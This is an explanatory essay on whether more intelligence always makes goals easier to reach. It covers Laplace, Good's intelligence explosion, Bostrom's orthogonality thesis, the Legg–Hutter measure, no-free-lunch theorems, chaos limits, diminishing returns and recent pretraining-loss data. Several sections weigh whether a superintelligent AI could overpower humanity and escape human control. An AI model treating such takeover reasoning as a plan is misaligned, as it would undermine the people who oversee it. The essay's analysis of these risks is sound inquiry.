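# Does greater intelligence always make goals more achievable?

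## The claim that more intelligence makes any goal easier to reach

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to reach its goals, whatever they are. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. If this assumption holds without limit, a machine far more intelligent than people could achieve almost anything, and people who disliked its goals could do little about it. That conclusion needs other support if the assumption holds only for some goals or only up to a point.

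### From Laplace to Bostrom

The idea of an intelligence without limits dates back at least to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in his *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could analyze all of that information. To that mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. His model was astronomy, because astronomers had predicted the return of Halley's comet. He thought that a molecule of air follows laws just as strict as a planet's, and that the only difference comes from human ignorance.

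Most of what Laplace gives his imagined intelligence is data about positions and forces. Only its capacity to analyse them is intelligence in the ordinary sense, and without the data it would have nothing to analyse. In the philosopher Rom Harré's reading, Laplace saw ignorance of the starting conditions as the only obstacle to complete knowledge. The imagined being also foresees everything, but Laplace gave it no means of acting to change anything.

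I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, brought machines that act into the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. People would then hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result would be either utopia or human extermination. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. There, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

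Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, argues for this claim from human history in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He points out that early humans had no claws, armour or venom, yet their descendants walked on the Moon. To people who object that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that human minds invented guns, and they invented money too. He also lists feats that sound absurd when a single source promises them all, including a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

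The history is good evidence that intelligence can produce tools, wealth and weapons where none existed, but weaker evidence of what a single agent could do in a few years. Humanity's gains took the whole species a very long time, and each generation started with what earlier ones had built. A newcomer today, however intelligent, would also face others who are already armed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made both a strong and a cautious version of the claim. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He thinks it quite possible that the first one would have no rival and could "bring about almost any possible outcome". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he writes more cautiously that improvements in rationality and intelligence "will tend to improve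 an agent's decision-making" and so make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals. He goes on to list several exceptions.

### The terms

From here on, *intelligence* means the ability to learn, reason, predict and plan. Bostrom's definition is similar: "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Neither definition includes the results an agent gets. Some formal measures, such as the one devised by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, do score an agent by its results across a vast range of tasks, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. *Power* means the ability to change the world as one wishes, whether through reasoning, money, equipment, authority, allies or anything else. Defining the two terms separately leaves open how much power intelligence brings.

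Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis concerns which goals an agent can have, and it could be true even if intelligence were no help in counting sand. Intelligence helps with some goals far more than with others, and an agent that wants to stay ignorant of certain facts may even have reason to avoid learning.

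An example illustrates the remaining terms. Suppose the best doctors correctly diagnose 70 in 100 patients from a fixed set of test results, and the best possible reading of the same results would get 85 right. The *ceiling* is 85, the best that any agent could do with that information and those options. The *headroom* is 15, the gap between present human performance and the ceiling. The *marginal return to intelligence* is the number of extra correct diagnoses a slightly more intelligent doctor would make, with the tests, the time and everything else unchanged. A new scanner might raise the ceiling to 95. The scanner is a *complementary input*, something other than intelligence that the task also needs.

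Luck makes agents harder to compare, since a wise choice can end badly. Decision theorists therefore judge a choice by its *expected utility*. They give each possible outcome a number for how well it serves the goal, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. A gamble with a 0.7 chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 7. It is a better choice than a guaranteed 6, even though it will turn out worse three times in ten.

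### Four versions of the claim

People who argue over whether intelligence helps often run four different claims together, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The most modest version of the claim is that more intelligence *never hurts*: whatever the goal, a more intelligent agent does at least as well as a less intelligent one. One bad result is not enough to refute this. If a treasure lies behind the left-hand door, a less intelligent agent that always goes left will beat a careful searcher. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), makes this point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI does best on average across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more, but it does not get the highest reward in each one. So a counterexample has to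 show that the extra intelligence itself lowers *expected* utility.

More intelligence does not always make a goal easier to reach. As Bostrom notes, information never has negative value in the standard models, but these models assume that the agent does not care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and that other agents cannot see what it knows. If others can see what an agent knows, they may treat it differently. Thinking also takes resources. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A defender of the claim can reply that it concerns only intelligence that takes no resources. That reply answers the sea squirt example, but not the case where rivals can see what an agent knows.

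A stronger claim is that every increase in intelligence brings some gain. A single task on which extra intelligence changes nothing is enough to refute this, and Bostrom himself gives counterexamples. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own intelligence, and an agent that values knowledge only for its uses gains nothing from a fact that will never affect its decisions. The claim is therefore false as a universal law, but it is still open to dispute how common the exceptions are and whether they include the goals that people worry about.

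Another claim is that the *returns do not shrink*, so that each further step in intelligence brings at least as much as the one before. This is false for any goal with a best possible result. A player's chance of winning, for example, cannot exceed 1, so equal steps in intelligence cannot keep adding equal amounts to it forever. This argument does not apply to calculating the digits of pi, another of Bostrom's examples, because that goal has no maximum.

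Good's intelligence explosion depends on this version more than on the others. If improvements become much harder to make with each generation of machines, the process could slow drastically even though each generation is more intelligent than the last. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence itself has an upper bound. In remarks quoted in 2026 by Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio and compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, since a ball that is already nearly round can't get much rounder. He grants that individual humans are not quite at the bound.

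The last version of the claim is that enough intelligence is *sufficient to prevail over humanity*. This is about the total advantage that intelligence gives, whereas the claim about shrinking returns was about how much each increase adds. Each increase could add less than the one before, and the total could still be more than people could resist. The total could also fall short even if every increase helped, because people start with the factories, the power stations and the armies. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

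To refute this version, a critic would have to show either that winning takes something an AI could not get in time by reasoning, buying, stealing or persuading, or that people are already close to the best possible level at the skills that would decide the contest. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) stresses the second condition. People's disadvantage might be small if they are close to that level, perhaps with the help of narrow AI tools, but it would be serious if they are far from it. Pointing out that no agent is all-powerful meets neither condition. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that markets, societies and ecosystems react to whatever an AI does, and that nobody can predict such systems both accurately and efficiently. This is a reason to doubt that an AI could control the world totally, but to defeat people, it would only need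 to do better than they did in the same unpredictable surroundings.

### Three reasons why more intelligence may add nothing

The simplest reason greater intelligence may not help is that people already do the task perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against someone who knows how.

Chess also has a board, fixed rules and no hidden information, but it leaves a lot of room to improve on human play. AI Impacts notes that the best program has beaten the best human since 1997, which shows that human champions were some way below the best possible play. Success in chess also depends almost entirely on thought. A program doesn't need experiments to learn where the pieces are or equipment to move them, so better analysis leads directly to better results.

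People disagree about how much of the world is like chess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion also quotes, think that AI can "blow past human performance" in relatively few real-world tasks, because in the others chance limits performance and people are already near that limit. AI Impacts doubts that people are so close to it, since they are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. Recent evidence from mathematics supports this doubt. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had stood for 87 years, so human mathematicians were evidently well below the limit. But mathematics, like chess, requires little besides thought, so the result doesn't easily generalize to medicine or politics.

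Greater intelligence does not help with some tasks because they are so hard that no agent could do them well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call this a low ceiling, and their main example is chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a tiny measurement error soon ruins the forecast. They put the limit for detailed weather simulations at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. They make the same point in reply to Laplace, who argued that exact knowledge of the present would be enough to predict the future. Even if he was right, every real instrument has finite precision, and approximate knowledge of a chaotic system does not give even an approximate forecast for long.

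It is sometimes possible to reach a goal without being able to forecast the events that affect it. A farmer who cannot know whether it will rain in three weeks can still build a barn to keep the harvest dry. Nobody can plan a pinball shot through more than a few bounces, but AI Impacts observes that a machine could still beat a person by reacting faster or by steering the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

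The third reason is that a goal may require something besides intelligence that is missing. A chemist with no laboratory may think of better and better experiments but learn nothing from them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, explains this in economists' terms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does not help much once the planes run out. He gives particle physics as a scientific example, where ingenious people have produced many theories but accelerators have produced too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work*, a Brookings paper by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu, builds the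 same idea into a model of the whole economy. Output in the model depends on both intelligence and physical capacity, and the returns to intelligence level off because physical capacity cannot grow as fast.

Of the three obstacles, intelligence has the best chance of removing a missing input. The chemist may find a way to pay for a laboratory, but no amount of ingenuity will turn a draw between two perfect tic-tac-toe players into a win. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first but less as it finds ways around them, so he asks of any task "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" Extra intelligence may hardly help the physicists within a week, but it may help them a lot over twenty years if some of it goes into designing the accelerator and persuading someone to fund it.

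## Whether the claim is true by definition

Even the best-known measure that scores an agent by its results does not make the claim true by definition, although such measures seem to make it untestable.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically so that it could apply to a person, a dog or a program.

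In their set-up, an agent repeatedly picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward each time. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward.

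The measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *π* is the agent, defined as its complete rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. Each *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected reward in an environment, meaning its total reward averaged over chance events. *K(μ)* is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight, 2 to the power −*K(μ)*, therefore halves with each extra bit. The agent's score, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

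Some weighting is unavoidable because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. They illustrate it with an intelligence-test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People reject 58 because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated, and an agent that also prefers simpler rules will tend to score well on Υ.

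The measure also favors breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have succeeded and mostly repeats them would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but Legg and Hutter argue that it would score higher because its method works at least a little in a great many environments.

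AIXI does best on average, so it has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every environment in *E* as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments in which that observation was likely and lowers the rest. Then it works through every possible future for each action it could take and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. Even if one could, there would be far too many futures to examine. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, still treat this kind of agent as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, but they say a real superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

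### Why a higher score does not guarantee success

Suppose that only three environments exist and that two agents earn the expected rewards below. The numbers are invented.

| Environment | Shortest description | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer always pays | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The paying answer alternates | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The obvious answer is a trap | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
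| **Score (weighted total)** | | | **0.55** | **0.35** |

Agent A is more intelligent by this measure, but it does much worse in the trap. In Legg and Hutter's own example, learning leads the player into the trap. A questioner pays the player ten dollars for each "yes", but in the thirteenth round shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who never noticed that "yes" earns money might say "no" and survive.

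Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any two agents with different scores, the lower scorer does better in some computable environment. They find a point where the two agents have seen exactly the same things but choose different actions. They then construct an environment that replays events up to that point, gives full reward forever to any agent that chooses the lower scorer's action, and gives no reward to the others.

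Such environments are contrived, and the proof does not show that agents often meet them. A higher score also does not guarantee that an agent does better in most environments, because an agent that is far better in the most heavily weighted environment can outscore a rival that is slightly better in all the others. The definition guarantees only that a higher-scoring agent does better on average under one particular weighting, while arguments about AI risk concern specific goals, such as winning a war, in the actual world.

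### The no-free-lunch theorems

There is a well-known mathematical result that seems to show that no agent can be better than another in general. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for the best option among many, such as the lowest point in a landscape. The landscape has a finite number of points and a finite number of possible heights. The program checks one new point at a time and can use the heights it has already found to decide where to look next. Their first theorem is

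$$\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_f P(d\mid f,m,a_2)$$

In this equation, *f* is a landscape, and the sum runs over every possible landscape. *P* is a probability, *m* is the number of points checked, *d* is the list of heights found, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are any two search programs. The equation means that, across all landscapes, both programs find any given list of heights equally often. So no program beats random search on average. For example, a program that always moves uphill is, on average, as good at finding low ground as one that always moves downhill.

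In one example, a player may open two of three boxes, each of which is either empty or holds a coin. The player finds at least one coin in six of the eight possible arrangements, whichever boxes they open and however they use the first result to choose the second box. Opening the first box gives no information about the others, because an unopened box holds a coin in exactly half of the arrangements that fit what the player has already seen. Greater intelligence therefore doesn't help the player find a coin.

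The theorem depends on giving every possible landscape equal weight, and nearly all of those are random jumbles. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) notes that all but a tiny fraction of long sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. Real landscapes have more order, since the ground next to a low point is usually low too. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the equal-weight assumption absurd for any real situation and points out that everyone, including scientists, constantly relies on a bias towards simplicity and structure.

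The Legg–Hutter weights include such a bias. Orderly environments count for more, so an agent that looks for order scores higher on average. In the table above, each agent's unweighted rewards add up to 1.4, so agent A's whole lead comes from the weights.

Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face in practice are not spread evenly over all possibilities. But they warn that a program must suit the particular structure of those problems to do well. Search programs for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, do well because researchers spent years fitting them to the kinds of maps they cared about. Wolpert and Macready's result also holds for some uneven spreads of problems. If each box independently has a nine in ten chance of holding a coin, for instance, the player finds more coins, but every way of choosing boxes is still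 equally good.

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a general advantage depends on the world having patterns of a kind the agent can find. There is excellent evidence that it does, because neither science nor everyday learning would work otherwise. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) reports that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists, but that conclusion is too strong. The evidence for the exact Legg–Hutter weights, which halve with every bit, is much weaker than the evidence for patterns in general. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify the formula.

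### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter must choose a *reference machine*, a universal computer with its own programming language, before they can calculate *K*. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can translate another's programs, and the lengths differ by at most the length of the translator. But the weights are powers of two, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

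Suppose that on another machine the trap has a 1-bit description and the game that always rewards the same answer has a 3-bit one. Agent A's score then falls to 0.25 and agent B's rises to 0.5, so B now ranks as more intelligent than A, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter showed that without that restriction, for any version of AIXI, some reference machine gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can get as close as you like to the top score if the machine is chosen to suit it. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

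AIXI uses a reference machine to decide which environments are probable, and a bad choice of machine can ruin its behavior. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI almost certain that any departure from some fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and while it follows the routine it never discovers that this belief is false. In a game of predicting a string of ones and zeros, such an AIXI might get only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. Unlimited computing power does not help, because AIXI reasons correctly from a bad starting assumption.

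A variant that explores more can overcome a bad start whichever machine its designers choose, but only by trying actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and no one would use them to compare real agents. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One attempt failed for mathematical reasons. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard. An agent that is better than another at nearly everything people care about will probably rank as more intelligent on most sensible machines. When two agents have different strengths, their ranking may depend mainly on the choice of machine.

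### Stalin and equal starting resources

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a less technical objection in his May 2026 blog post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He considered defining it as skill with abstract concepts instead, but he notes that physicists are not running the world and that the most powerful people are not the best at this.

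The objection works against anyone who judges intelligence by what a person has achieved. It is weaker against the formal measure, which treats the agent as only a rule for choosing actions and everything else as part of the environment. To compare Stalin with a physicist, Legg and Hutter would have to put each in charge of the Soviet Union, then each in the same laboratory, and so on through a vast number of other situations. Stalin's control of the Soviet state would give him no advantage, because the physicist would have it too.

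Yudkowsky faced a similar objection in 2008, after he proposed a measure of success in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good as the one an agent achieves, the agent has an *optimization power* of about 20 bits, because halving the possibilities 20 times leaves about one in a million. The first commenter asked how this differed from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with this number. In his next post, according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he proposed dividing the number by the resources the agent needed.

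The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and suggested studying how output changes as each input changes. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that division was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, yet the second mind is probably better designed. He said he really had an ordering by "superior performance with the same resources". By that standard, he thinks human engineers are more intelligent than natural selection, because they would have produced far better designs given the same 3.85 billion years and the same number of trials.

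Such an ordering may leave some pairs of agents unranked, since each may do better than the other at some tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that intelligence is a single quantity, in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website. They add that gains in intelligence "may not always translate directly into gains in power". So even two of the best-known proponents of the AI takeover argument do not treat intelligence and power as linked by definition.

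It is less clear whether computing power should count among the resources. Legg and Hutter think it should not. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. The reply to Patel does not depend on the answer, because it only requires equal money, weapons and authority.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum post, points out that measuring how fast people gain power does not separate intelligence from inherited power either, because assets make it much easier to acquire more assets. A mediocre investor with a billion dollars will usually gain more in a year than a brilliant one with a thousand.

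Stalin is a harder case than an heir to a fortune, because he was a shoemaker's son and millions of people who started with as much as he did ended up with far less power. But a single career is weak evidence of ability, because luck matters so much. Most of those people also never tried to rule a country, so their lack of power is no sign of low intelligence. A fair comparison would give people the same start and the same goal, and average the results over many attempts.

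If "more intelligent" meant "does better in the comparison", even a fair comparison could not test the claim. Stalin's ruthlessness would then count as intelligence to the extent that it helped him. The computer scientist John McCarthy, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence more narrowly as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition excludes money and physical strength, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the computational part on its own.

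Researchers can measure the ability to learn, reason, predict and plan separately from success at a particular goal. They could test people or programs on unfamiliar puzzles, give them equal resources, and then see whether the high scorers do better at running a business. The high scorers might do no better. Psychologists already do something similar with IQ tests. Legg and Hutter note that the scores predict academic success well, while Patel cites evidence that an individual's IQ is only modestly correlated with income. Both are real findings because the tests measure something other than grades or pay.

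## What diminishing returns means and how the scale changes the answer

Intelligence has diminishing returns if each equal step in intelligence brings a smaller gain than the one before. Whether it does depends on what counts as an equal step and on the scale used to measure the gain, and changing either can turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. A test doesn't necessarily define equal steps, because it can show that one agent is more capable than another without showing how much more.

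### Three curves

"Diminishing returns" in AI can refer to any of three relationships: how a model's quality depends on the computing power that went into it, how its performance on a task depends on its quality, and how much its performance helps someone reach a goal. Any of these curves can flatten while another gets steeper.

Developers of language models often measure quality by *loss*, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept that each increase in computing power lowers the loss by less. But that pattern describes a single method of building models, and the methods improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public designs and training texts of different years from 2019 to 2025. They found that, for the same computing budget, better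 data had made training 12 times as efficient and better designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Developers can therefore make steady progress by improving their methods, even if adding computing power brings diminishing returns under each one.

The relationship between performance and achieving a goal can have almost any shape. If a student needs 70 marks to enter medical school, going from 50 to 60 doesn't get them in, going from 65 to 70 does, and going from 70 to 90 makes no further difference, even if the student learned equally fast throughout.

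### Tasks in which every step must succeed

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of finishing two steps is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and its chance of finishing 69 steps is about 50%. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it has an even chance of finishing about 693. In general, if *p* is the accuracy per step, the number of steps the agent can finish with probability *s* is

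$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement if the steps are separate jobs. A clinic that reads 1,000 unrelated scans would get nine more right. But if every step in a chain must succeed, the same improvement makes the longest feasible task about ten times as long.

Shrinking gains in accuracy can produce steady exponential growth in the length of task an agent can finish. An agent that gets each step right 50% of the time has an even chance of finishing a one-step task. For the same chance on two steps it needs 71% accuracy, then 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. Each doubling in length takes a smaller gain in accuracy, falling from 21 percentage points to 13, 8 and 4. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this could explain results from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR measures the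 length of a software task by the time people need for it, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on a later update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months.

To test how models cope with long tasks, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, its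 chance would not have fallen to half until about turn 69. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on the first step.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers showed this by planting wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Making the models larger did not fix this. Qwen3 models that had learned to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

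Sinha and colleagues also gave leading models of 2025 many words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 99.99% per step and Claude-4 Sonnet's about 99.95%, a difference that a short test would hardly detect.

The formula fails when an agent can correct its mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, it can go as far as one with 99.9% accuracy that never checks. If it catches every error and retries the step, it can finish a task of any length. It then needs about 101 attempts for every 100 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% would save only about one of them. So the same improvement can make a task ten times as long possible when the agent can't correct its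 mistakes, but saves only about 1% of the work when it can correct them all. Programmers can usually fix code that fails and run it again, but surgeons often can't try again.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every step. An agent with an average accuracy of 99% might do 99 steps perfectly but never be able to do the hundredth, so it would never finish the task.

### The same improvement in chess

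Chess players measure their strength in Elo points, a rating based on their results against one another. The table shows what a rating lead means for the stronger player, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Rating lead | Odds in the stronger player's favor | Expected share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
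| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

A player who gains 200 points a year against a fixed opponent improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale. The player's odds grow exponentially, more than tripling every year. The player's share of the game points shows diminishing returns, with gains of 26 percentage points, then 15, 6 and 2. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the first two scales in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on how AI might speed up its own development. He points out that people who say chess programs have improved only linearly could equally well say that they have improved exponentially.

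Draws make the difference between scales even larger. Most experts believe that chess ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose two near-perfect players each make a losing mistake in one game out of 100 and draw all the others. If one of them cuts its mistakes to one game in 1,000, then over 1,000 games it will win about ten, lose about one and draw the rest. It has become ten times as reliable, but its share of the points has risen only from 50% to about 50.5%, a gain of about three Elo points.

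Each of these scales is valid, and the goal determines which one to use, because the marginal return to intelligence is how much more of a goal an agent achieves. Someone who has bet on a single game should look at the chance of winning it, while someone who only wants to be the world's top-ranked player needs to be just slightly better than everyone else.

The goal does not determine how to measure intelligence, though. Ord notes that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would still be unclear what numbers to give them. The same progress could show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another. A claim about diminishing returns is much clearer if it is about something people can count, such as the extra result from another million dollars, another year or twice the computing power.

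Some scales can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. An engineer might measure a machine by the average time between its failures. As Ord says, that time becomes infinite when the machine reaches 100% reliability. Likewise, an infinite score on METR's measure would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test.

### OpenAI's record of falling loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki wants AI companies to use the loss after pretraining as a shared measure of progress.

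Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model takes the first three words as input and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the loss for a text is the average over all its tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

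According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. How large the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 looks also depends on the scale. The typical probability of the right token rose only from about 40% to 47%, but probabilities multiply along a passage, so a typical 100-token passage became about three million times as likely.

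METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The figures cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of their training.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's models are still getting better at prediction. It is weaker evidence about the returns to computing power, because the chart shows dates rather than how much computing went into each model, which Raschka would like to see. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the decline was fast because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and quickly caught up. If so,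 the fast decline may not last. Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

Loss is also an incomplete guide to what a model can do. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal. Nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training, including *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that loss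 can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning.

The opposite also happened in 2026, when the loss began to fall faster but two broad indices of capability did not speed up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that some models make better use of long answers than others. Earlier, around the time models that reason before answering arrived, the research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures but not on a fourth, in which models get only five attempts to write working code and cannot use outside tools.

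A model could have infinite loss and still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. They also report that Pachocki's post lists an unknown floor among the problems with the measure. There must be some floor above zero, since nobody could always predict what name a programmer will give to a variable, but a model's usefulness need not flatten out at the same point as its loss.

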